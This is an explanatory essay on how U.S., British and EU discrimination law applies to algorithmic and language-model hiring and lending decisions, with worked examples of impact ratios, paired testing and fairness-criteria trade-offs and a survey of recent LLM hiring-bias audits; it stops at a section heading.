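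*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) defined discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute preference for many state jobs, and over 98 percent of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, repeatedly did well on civil service examinations but still ranked behind men with lower scores. The legislators knew the law would disadvantage women. The Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least in part "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it, so the legislators' knowledge was not enough.

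Cole chose the five-year rule because it would exclude women, while Reed chose it in spite of that effect. Under this distinction, only Cole would violate the Constitution if both ran government agencies. Under *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), judges looking for a discriminatory purpose consider evidence such as the events leading up to a decision and any departures from normal procedure.

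American law can find intentional discrimination without hostility. When a policy openly classifies people by sex, a plaintiff doesn't need to prove a bad motive as well. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women, on average, live longer. The generalization was accurate and nobody claimed that the employer disliked women, but the Supreme Court found a violation of Title VII because the employer had treated individuals worse because of their sex. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Court reached the same result for a battery maker that barred fertile women from jobs involving lead, even though its stated aim was to protect their future children.

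### When a stated reason is a pretext

Few employers announce that they prefer men, so plaintiffs usually have to prove disparate treatment indirectly. The standard method comes from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer in a round of layoffs. He joined protests against the company, including one in which drivers blocked the roads to its plant with their cars. When the company advertised for mechanics, he applied, and it turned him down because of the protest.

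The Supreme Court set out a sequence that courts still use. The applicant must first show that he belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and was rejected, and that the employer kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then offer a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason. Finally, the applicant can try to show that the reason is a pretext. Green might have done this by proving that the company had rehired white workers who took part in comparably serious acts.

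The evidence the Court suggested to Green resembles a paired test that uses real people to check whether the stated reason is faithful. But giving an unfaithful reason is not itself illegal under Title VII. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a judge who disbelieves an employer's explanation may infer discrimination but does not have to. The employer could be lying to hide something other than discrimination, such as a favor to a friend's son.

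That inference is weaker when a language model writes the explanation. A manager who says Danielle lacked experience and then hires Daniel on the same record probably knew the explanation was false and had something to hide. If a model gives the same explanation, the employer may have believed it, so a paired test could prove the explanation wrong without showing that anyone was covering something up. The method was designed to expose a concealed motive, so it does not transfer easily to a system that can produce false reasons without one.

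Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may request them. This duty applies whatever the lender's motive, and saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score does not satisfy it. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. An applicant can therefore have grounds to complain about an inaccurate explanation even if the decision itself was lawful.

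This duty is the closest American law comes to the stronger reasons standard, but it doesn't require a full account of the decision. A lender may cite "length of employment" without explaining how it affected the score or why it should matter. Danielle also can't learn from the notice how the lender would have treated a man with her record. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, rewrote other parts of it in 2026, but the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* still lists notification of adverse decisions among the topics it covers.

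### Direct discrimination without a hostile motive

British judges ask why the claimant was treated worse, and the reason can be a protected attribute even if the person responsible did not realize it. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), a man who had brought race discrimination complaints against the transport authority applied for another job there and did badly in the interview. A tribunal found that his earlier complaints had consciously or subconsciously influenced the interviewers. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this was enough for victimization, which means treating someone worse for having complained. Lord Nicholls reasoned that subconscious influence should also be enough for direct race discrimination, because people may be unable to admit, even to themselves, that race affected them.

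The Supreme Court went further in the JFS case (2009), where five of the nine justices found direct discrimination even though the school had acted on a sincere religious conviction. JFS, a popular Jewish school in London, gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognized as Jewish. It turned down a boy whose mother had converted through a non-Orthodox synagogue. Lord Phillips said that he was not accusing anyone of racism in the ordinary sense, but the majority considered a test of descent through the mother to be a test of ethnic origin. A court doesn't need to explore the decision-maker's mind when the criterion is itself discriminatory, only when the reason for the treatment isn't apparent from the criterion.

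The European Court of Justice considered a less obvious criterion, location, in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company normally installed meters about 1.7 meters up, but in one mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa it put them six or seven meters up, where residents could not easily read them. The company said that people there tampered with meters. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma, complained. The court held that the policy would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, and left the Bulgarian authorities to decide whether it had. Assumptions that Roma people stole electricity could be evidence of such a reason, even though the policy named only a place.

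Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth apply these cases to software in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). Most legal scholars had treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify by showing that its practice is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. British law offers almost no such defense for direct discrimination, except when it is based on age. If a model's bias counts as direct discrimination, its owner can't escape liability by proving that the model is accurate or useful.

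"Directly Discriminatory Algorithms" describes two ways a model could discriminate directly. Under the reasoning in *JFS*, a model's criterion may be inherently discriminatory because it is a protected attribute or corresponds closely enough to one. Amazon built an experimental recruiting tool that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Only women lose out when a model penalises attendance at a women's college, although most women did not attend one. The same is true of pregnancy, and European courts have long treated pregnancy discrimination as sex discrimination. Under the reasoning in *Nagarajan*, the outcome may also be affected by the prejudice of the people who build the system or supply the decisions from which it learns.

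Their argument is strongest for criteria like the women's colleges and weaker for one like an employment gap, which is more common among women but also affects many men. A British court would probably treat a rule against gaps as indirect discrimination and ask whether the employer could justify it. The argument is also harder to apply when a model weighs thousands of small signals, because the model might combine signals that don't individually correspond to sex into something that does. Evidence from inside the model could then help a court decide why Danielle was treated worse, though a probe alone would not be enough.

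### Who could have the intent?

Xiang and Raji reject a common machine learning definition of disparate treatment, which equates it with using a protected attribute as an input. They argue that the legal question is whether a discriminatory intent motivated the accused, and that an algorithm cannot have intent by itself because intent is a human characteristic. They doubt that disparate treatment applies at all to the non-human parts of a system. To show disparate treatment, an engineer who finds a column marked "sex" in a program still has to connect it to a decision by a person or company.

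The objection that a variable is not a motive is correct, but *Manhart* and *Johnson Controls* limit how far it goes. If a developer deliberately writes a rule that requires five years of men and three of women, the employer that adopts it has openly classified people by sex. A court would not need to find intent inside the software, and the rule would still classify people by sex even if the employer wanted to help women. Similarly, the Supreme Court reasoned in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that an employer violates Title VII if it intentionally treats an employee worse and would have decided differently had the employee's sex been different.

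A rule that a model learned on its own is harder to classify. Suppose a language model rejects Danielle and accepts Daniel on the same record, though nobody told it to do so. The paired test shows that a sign of sex changed the decision, but not that anyone intended the change. The employer may not have known about the rule, and the developer may have chosen the training data carelessly, but disparate treatment has traditionally required more than carelessness.

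The employer's position changes once an auditor reports the problem. Under *Feeney*, an employer that keeps the model because it is cheap acts in spite of the harm rather than because of it. Danielle's lawyer could reply that *Feeney* concerned a neutral rule about veterans, while an employer that knowingly applies a rule under which women's names lower the score is closer to the battery maker, whose policy explicitly treated women differently. The reply seems stronger the more clearly the auditor can show that the model responds to sex itself and not to a qualification more common among men.

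Employers can be liable for a prejudice that the final decision-maker did not share. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors who were hostile to an employee's service in the Army Reserve made reports that led a hospital manager to fire him. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable even if the manager had no hostility of her own. A model's score could influence a manager much as a biased report does. But the supervisors in *Staub* wanted the employee fired, and it is doubtful that a model has any comparable intent.

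A federal judge in California considered a software developer's intent in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She let his disparate impact claims continue. She also accepted that a software company could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it part of the job of rejecting applicants.

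The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) uses this gap to argue that laws against disparate treatment cannot deal with most biased AI, because developers rarely design systems to discriminate and often keep their data and designs secret. The Leadership Conference is an advocacy coalition, but *Mobley* supports its point. Without a disparate impact claim, Mobley's original case would have ended before he could use the legal process to get evidence about how the software worked.

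### Proof by experiment

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, are more hopeful. They point out that human decisions are already opaque, because people lie about their reasons and often don't know them. Nobody can rerun a manager's decision with a different applicant, but anyone with access to a model can change one feature of an application and see whether the decision changes. A court can learn what it needs by running the model and examining the data that went into it, even though reading the code may reveal little about what the model will do.

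Their argument depends on the distinction between a "screener", a program that gives each applicant a score, and a "trainer", the program that produced the screener from past data to meet some objective. If a screener recommends fewer women, an investigator can check whether it uses sex, whether the developer chose a bad objective or left out useful information, and whether the trainer failed to meet that objective. The disparity may also reflect real differences between the groups, perhaps because one had worse schools. These explanations tend to be hard to separate when a human manager makes the decision. With an algorithm, the developer had to choose the objective and the data explicitly, and records of those choices may exist.

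Neither Kleinberg and colleagues nor Xiang and Raji attribute a motive to the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to focus on the people who build it, and they describe human choices as the weak point of every algorithm. The two groups disagree mainly about how much an experiment on the software can settle. Kleinberg and colleagues think it can show where a disparity came from. Xiang and Raji would add that a court still has to match that finding to a legal theory, and that the finding may not fit a theory based on motive.

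Kleinberg and colleagues' case for transparency also depends on the law requiring developers to store the training data and other components and make them available for examination. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. They also had in mind a screener trained for one task, such as predicting a salesperson's revenue. A general language model first learns to predict text, and the company that trained it is usually not the employer that uses it. Danielle's lawyer could still run paired tests on it, but would find no objective in its initial training that defines a good employee.

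Checking a model's inputs is one way to avoid searching for motives. Xiang and Raji describe a 2019 proposal by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development to protect housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they used no protected attributes or close proxies. They object that the presence or absence of such inputs does not show whether the algorithm caused a disparity. The department left that defense out of its final rule in 2020.

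Talia Gillis developed a fuller case against this approach in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). Using real mortgage data, she simulated a lender that sets prices with machine learning. Large data sets contain so many correlations, and the models are so flexible, that removing race from the inputs cannot guarantee that race does not affect the result. Gillis considers three stronger remedies: removing proxies as well, allowing only inputs that a regulator has approved in advance, and canceling out the influence of race statistically. She argues that they do not achieve their own aims, may be unworkable, and do not account for the benefits that accurate prediction can bring to people whom lenders have long excluded.

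Gillis makes a strong case against certifying a model as fair just because its inputs look acceptable, and would have regulators test the prices it produces instead. But a test of outcomes also needs a standard. A regulator has to decide which borrowers are similar enough to deserve the same price and how large a disparity is acceptable. It also needs a law that covers unintended effects. The usual legal basis is disparate impact, which the federal government has now rejected in lending.

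### When correcting an effect becomes discrimination

These doctrines reflect two ideas about the purpose of discrimination law. Anticlassification is the principle that nobody should classify people by a protected attribute. Antisubordination is the principle that the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if this sometimes requires treating their members differently. Xiang and Raji observe that machine-learning researchers know anticlassification as "fairness through unawareness" but rarely name antisubordination as a goal. They also point out that American law protects people of every race and sex, so white men can use it to challenge programs meant to help other groups.

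*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how the two principles can conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to firefighters seeking promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates. Because the city had to promote from among the top scorers, no Black candidate could have filled any of the vacancies then open. City officials feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the results. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, then sued for disparate treatment.

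The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. It held that the city had discarded the results because of race, which was discrimination even if the officials did not dislike white people and wanted to avoid a disparity. An employer could take such a step only if it had a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The majority found that New Haven had no such basis because the examinations were related to the job and nobody had shown that the city refused an equally good alternative.

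Some scholars take *Ricci* to mean that a company may break the law by changing a model after seeing that its results favor one race. Xiang and Raji report that others read the case more narrowly, because the Court emphasized the time and money the firefighters had spent preparing. Job applicants don't usually study for a company's screening model. The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it fairly for everyone. A company that compares several models before using any of them is therefore at less legal risk than one that cancels results applicants have already received.

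How the company corrects a model also matters, because Title VII separately bars employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs based on race or sex. A model that requires five years of men and three of women would achieve group parity in a way this provision seems to forbid. Replacing the five-year rule with a better measure of skill could narrow the gap without treating any applicant differently because of sex. In a separate opinion in *Ricci*, Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the Court had only postponed a larger conflict over whether disparate impact law is itself compatible with equal protection.

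### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which sets a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order calls such liability unconstitutional and tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, including under Title VII. It also directs the attorney general to look for ways to challenge state laws that impose it.

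Under the legal test for disparate impact, a defendant can justify a difference in outcomes, which does not fit the order's description of a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The order's argument about incentives is better. A company that fears being sued over unequal results may start to manage the racial balance of its decisions, as New Haven did, and anticlassification forbids this. Defenders of disparate impact can answer that the three steps encourage employers to look for better criteria rather than quotas. A president cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs may still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, but they are less likely to get help from the federal government.

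Title VI was easier to change because its effects rules were only in agency regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) removed them from its regulations on December 10, 2025. It relied on *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court said that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. The same decision had barred private plaintiffs from enforcing the effects rules, so once an agency drops them, a person harmed by an unintended disparity has little recourse under Title VI. The Commerce Department followed with a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in April, and the Department of Transportation (2026) did so in June. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported a similar change for schools in July.

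Organizations that receive federal money still have reason to measure effects. In July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued guidance advising recipients to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, and the law firm Pillsbury sees a tension between that guidance and the Justice Department's rule. The guidance addressed criteria that people choose as proxies, for example to favor minority applicants. To defend itself against a charge of intentional discrimination, a university might therefore have to study the racial effects of a preference for certain neighborhoods.

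The CFPB made a similar change for lenders. Its new version of Regulation B, published on April 22, 2026, and effective from July 21, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that the bureau does not read the act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes as referring to effects. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion that works as a proxy is unlawful only if someone designed or applied it "with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people based on a protected attribute.

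Under this wording, the rule would still apply if Cole's bank chose a criterion because it would exclude women. But under the bureau's interpretation, it would apparently not apply if a model found a proxy for sex by itself and nobody intended the result, however strongly the proxy affected decisions. Proving that the model used a proxy internally would not be enough without also proving a person's purpose. A British or EU court could find that the same model's decisions were direct or indirect discrimination without finding any such purpose.

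The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Washington on May 27, asks a federal court to strike down the new rule. The plaintiffs argue that the Supreme Court used the same phrase, "on the basis of", when it adopted the effects test in *Griggs*, and that a Senate report on the credit act cited the case. Regulation B had recognized the test since 1977, and bills to abolish it failed in Congress in 1995 and 1997. Two plaintiffs, both firms that test lending practices for bias, say they have already lost work as lenders responded to the change, which suggests how much fairness testing depended on the threat of liability.

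The National Urban League and an association of community developers brought a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Neither suit had led to a reported decision on the rule's validity by early December. Courts do not have to accept the bureau's reading, because the Supreme Court in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Rejected borrowers can also sue lenders directly and argue that the act covers effects. A lender could cite in its defense a provision of the act that protects anyone who follows the bureau's official rules in good faith, even if a court later finds those rules invalid.

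State law remains a separate risk for companies. Greenberg Traurig names New York and Illinois as states where courts and agencies have allowed disparate impact claims over credit. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the federal rule appeared. In employment, California's Fair Employment and Housing Act allows such claims without proof of intent, as Jhaveri-Weeks and Bellows (2018) explain in *Disparate-impact claims in employment and housing*.

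According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Judge Lin ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* on June 22, 2026, that Workday may be liable under California's law even to applicants who live elsewhere and want jobs in other states. Her reason was that Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it. The allegations about Black applicants, women and people over 40 are separate, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

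Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim under the federal Americans with Disabilities Act that the software rejects people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as employment gaps. Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if that describes the inputs accurately, the claim about proxies could still be true, because an employment history counts as a qualification and a gap in it may be due to illness.

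## What do equal outputs prove?

An auditor can test a claim like Workday's without reading any code, by submitting applications to the software and checking its decisions with group parity measures or paired tests.

### The two tests in numbers

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for warehouse jobs, and a model selects 100 of the men and 70 of the women for interview. Its selection rates are 50 percent and 35 percent, so women's rate is 0.70 of men's:

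impact ratio = 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, so this model fails. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have independent auditors calculate such ratios for automated hiring tools and to publish the results. But Gaebler, Goel and colleagues note in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that the law doesn't require employers to act on a low ratio.

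The ratio doesn't account for chance. If the model really favored neither sex, a gap this large between two groups of 200 would appear in only about one in 400 samples. With 20 applicants in each group, selecting 10 men and 7 women gives the same ratio, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. A model that selects 98 percent of men and 95 percent of women has a selection ratio of 0.97, but it rejects women 2.5 times as often as men.

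For the paired test, the auditor takes 1,000 résumés and submits each one as Daniel's and as Danielle's. The model makes the same decision in 950 pairs. In 40 pairs only Daniel gets the interview, and in 10 only Danielle does. The gap is (40 − 10) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the 50 pairs in which the decision changed. If the names made no systematic difference, those pairs should split about evenly:

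McNemar statistic = (40 − 10)² ÷ (40 + 10) = 18

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time, and a value of 18 or more about once in 45,000 times. To correct for small samples, some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 16.8 here. The statistic shows how confident the auditor can be that the model leans one way, but not how far it leans. The same 40 and 10 changed decisions among 100,000 pairs would also give 18, but the gap would be 0.03 percentage points.

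Like the five-year experience rule, a forklift requirement can pass the paired test and fail the four-fifths guideline. If the model interviews everyone with a forklift license, and 100 of the men and 70 of the women have one, changing an applicant's name changes no decision, but the impact ratio is 0.70. An auditor can't determine from either calculation whether the job requires a license.

### Why group criteria conflict

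Group parity does not account for the base rate, which is the share of suitable applicants in each group. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that even a perfect predictor would violate group parity when base rates differ. Other criteria compare a model's predictions with later outcomes, but these criteria can conflict with one another.

That conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Other researchers added that the scores were calibrated, meaning that at each score, about the same percentage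 of Black and white defendants reoffended.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three fairness conditions. Calibration within groups requires, for example, that 80 percent of the people in each group who score 0.8 are positive cases, such as suitable applicants. Balance for the positive class requires equal average scores for suitable men and suitable women. Balance for the negative class requires equal average scores for unsuitable men and unsuitable women.

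In the following example, a model gives every applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and the employer interviews those who score 0.8.

| | 100 men | 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 35 |
| Scored 0.8 | 50, of whom 40 are suitable | 25, of whom 20 are suitable |
| Scored 0.2 | 50, of whom 10 are suitable | 75, of whom 15 are suitable |
| Average score of suitable applicants | 0.68 | 0.54 |
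| Average score of unsuitable applicants | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Suitable applicants who get an interview | 80% | 57% |
| Unsuitable applicants who get an interview | 20% | 8% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since among both men and women, 80 percent of those who score 0.8 are suitable and 20 percent of those who score 0.2 are. But a suitable woman is much less likely than a suitable man to get an interview.

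A little algebra shows why adjusting the scores can't fix this. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate. Call the base rate *p*, the average score of suitable applicants *x* and the average score of unsuitable applicants *y*. Then, in each group:

*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*

The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same for men and women. With *p* at 0.50 for men and 0.35 for women, the only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the model identifies every suitable applicant with certainty. So all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three only when the data are close to one of those exceptions. Their result applies to human judges as well as software.

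*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) also showed that common fairness criteria conflict when the rate of reoffending differs between groups. An earlier version of the paper (2016) said that the difference in error rates ProPublica criticized was a direct consequence of applying a tool without predictive bias to such groups. That explains the difference but doesn't show that it is acceptable. Chouldechova warned that a tool without predictive bias can still have a disparate impact, depending on how and where courts use it.

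The base rates may be unreliable. COMPAS's critics and defenders mostly counted someone as reoffending if the police arrested them again, so a difference between groups may partly reflect whom the police arrest. In hiring, prejudice in supervisors' ratings can distort base rates in the same way. The theorem still applies to these numbers, but it doesn't establish whether they accurately measure reoffending or job performance.

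### Does fairness require equal rates?

If these criteria can't all hold, fairness may not require most of them. Hedden lists eleven and argues that, with the possible exception of calibration, none is necessary for fairness. In his example, each person has a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and a program must predict whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on the label as its score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. The people are split between two rooms, but the program ignores the rooms. Nobody could predict the results better, and it is hard to see how the program could be unfair to the people in either room.

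Suppose room A holds 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B holds 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. In each room, 10 of the 20 coins should land heads, so the base rates are equal. But the program predicts heads for 12 people in room A and 10 in room B, which violates group parity. The expected error rates also differ. Among people whose coins land tails, the program wrongly predicts heads for 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B. Among those whose coins land heads, it wrongly predicts tails for 10 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B. The scores are still calibrated, because the labels are accurate.

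The coin program would pass a paired test, since moving a person to the other room doesn't change the prediction. So Hedden's argument, which concerns criteria that an auditor can check from predictions and results alone, doesn't undermine paired testing.

A reply to Hedden, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the criteria aren't necessary for every system, but holds that the coin argument doesn't apply to most automated decision-making systems today and that some criteria may be necessary for widely used ones. A coin's label contains everything anyone could know about how it will land, so the program makes more mistakes in room B only because those coins are closer to fair. A résumé is much less complete. If a model overlooks suitable women more often than suitable men because its training records describe men's careers in more detail, the employer could collect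 better records, and women have a reasonable complaint if it doesn't.

Fleisher argues in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that the criteria are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness and that researchers should treat them as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the task and on what people know about how the system works. For instance, calibration often results from ordinary training for accuracy, so some researchers doubt that it helps much in detecting bias. When base rates are equal, a model can meet all three of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's conditions by giving everybody the same score, which doesn't help an employer choose between applicants.

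Fleisher's view fits the two calculations above better than a strict pass-or-fail test does. An impact ratio of 0.70 is a good reason to ask why the model selects fewer women, and the reason might be that the job really requires a forklift license. A ratio of 1.00 is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because a model can reach it by applying different standards to men and women.

### How a model can pass a simple test and fail a realistic one

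Paired tests avoid many of these problems because the two applications are designed to be equally good. But Karvonen and Marks found that the result can depend heavily on what else is in the prompt. Earlier studies had reported that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks repeated this kind of test with real résumés from information technology workers, changing the names and pronouns to suggest that a candidate was Black or white, or male or female. They tried four instructions against bias and averaged the results. One instruction warned the model not to discriminate either for or against historically disadvantaged groups.

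In the simple version, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from the company's careers page, and kept all the instructions against bias in the prompt. With text from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, a model that anyone can download, rose from 2 percentage points to 11 in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no.

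The racial gap disappeared when these three models wrote brief reasoning before answering. It returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10 percent of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that limit, so Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this part. Across the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

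Meta's page included phrases such as "people from all backgrounds", which might have encouraged models to favor minority candidates. When Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity-related passages, the gaps stayed about the same size. They also found gaps in the same direction with text from General Motors and from Palantir, a data analysis company.

Part of the explanation may be that the simple test was too easy. In that version, the four open models accepted between 86 and 95 percent of candidates, and a name can't change many decisions when nearly everyone gets an interview. With realistic details, Mistral Small 24B accepted only 40 percent, which left many more candidates near the borderline. But the acceptance rate can't explain everything, because Google's Gemma-3 27B became biased while still accepting 83 percent.

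The realistic test had limits too, since it usually left out a detailed job description, which nearly every employer would provide, and compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. It shows that a good result in one setting may not carry over to another, but its 12-point gap is not an estimate of the gap in actual hiring.

### Why audits disagree

Gaebler and colleagues used much more detailed applications: the résumés and video interview transcripts of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs, taken from the records of a large Texas school district. They first asked GPT-3.5 to rate the real applicants from 1 to 5 and calculated impact ratios. If a school interviewed only people rated 5, women, Black applicants and Hispanic applicants did better than men and white applicants. If it interviewed everyone rated 4 or above, white applicants did better and the sexes were nearly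 equal. At 3 or above, all the groups did about equally well. Most of these estimates were imprecise, but they show that the choice of cutoff can change which group an impact ratio favors without any change in the model's ratings.

Gaebler and colleagues then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and gave them to eight models from 2023 and early 2024. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

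Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found the opposite for GPT-3.5. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles with Black and white names, matched to real advertisements for entry-level jobs, and asked for a yes or no. GPT-3.5 favored white names by 2.12 points, more than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 big American companies. GPT-3.5 also favored men by 1.92 points. The 13 later models either showed no clear racial gap or favored Black names by up to 3 points. None of the 12 later models tested for gender bias clearly favored men.

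Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training may explain the reversal. Post-training is the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid objectionable answers, after it has learned to predict text. The theory is plausible, but the only 2023 model in their panel, GPT-3.5, already favored women and minorities in the teaching applications. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and they gave it different tasks. In one, it had to summarize and rate a long application, while in the other it had to give a one-word answer about a short profile and answered yes 91 percent of the time.

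*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested the theory more directly by comparing ten open models before and after post-training. On average, post-training shifted choices slightly toward Black and female candidates, but a few unusual models accounted for most of that shift. The change was more consistent for age, as eight of the ten models became less likely to choose older candidates.

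The wording of a job advertisement can matter as much as the model. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. When the advertisement emphasized diversity and equal opportunity, Black candidates averaged 8.45 and white candidates 7.16. When it included the phrases "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", the averages fell to a nearly equal 6.25 and 6.16. Women scored slightly lower than men for jobs described with words like "competitive" and "decisive", and higher for jobs described as "collaborative" and "supportive".

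These results differ from those of Karvonen and Marks, who found that deleting Meta's diversity passages made little difference. Kitahara and Yamaguchi used much smaller models and wrote advertisements that contrasted strongly in tone. They also changed the job titles in the comparison between men and women, although the effect persisted when they showed only the descriptions.

Some studies find the bias that critics of hiring software originally feared. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote nameless résumés for 100 jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteer work and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women, such as volunteering at a mosque or building custom computers. Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese and Caucasian male markers did best overall. Those with Indian or Malay markers tended to do worst, and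 the ones with female markers were often at the bottom.

Unlike a name, a hobby can be relevant to a job, since a robotics club might suggest technical ability. Tan and colleagues tested for this by changing only the languages listed on some résumés, for jobs that didn't require a particular language. The Chinese version won most often in all four models. The study measures how models respond to deliberately stereotyped signals, but an auditor looking only for bias against white men would have missed this pattern.

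Other audits state the protected attribute outright. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate loan, job and apartment applicants described in phrases like "a young Black woman". On a 100-point scale, Black applicants averaged 0.9 to 1.6 points more than white applicants with the same finances or work record, and women averaged 0.4 to 0.7 points more than men. But one recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave Black loan applicants lower ratings.

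The result in Chupilkin's title needs careful interpretation because it combines race and sex with education. White men without degrees scored about 3 to 4 points below Black women with degrees. In lending and hiring, the separate effect of having a degree is more than half the size of that gap, and a lender or employer may be entitled to consider degrees. It is also unclear how many decisions a one-point difference would change.

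Recent tests using American names or explicit labels more often find a preference for Black and female candidates than against them. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found a preference for women in five models given Japanese résumés, even when the models were told to ignore names and gender. But the Singapore results show that this preference doesn't extend to minorities in general, and there are too many exceptions to predict what a particular model will do. An employer that wants to know has to test its own model with its own prompt and the kind of applications it receives.

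### Bias that an average or a single-model audit can miss

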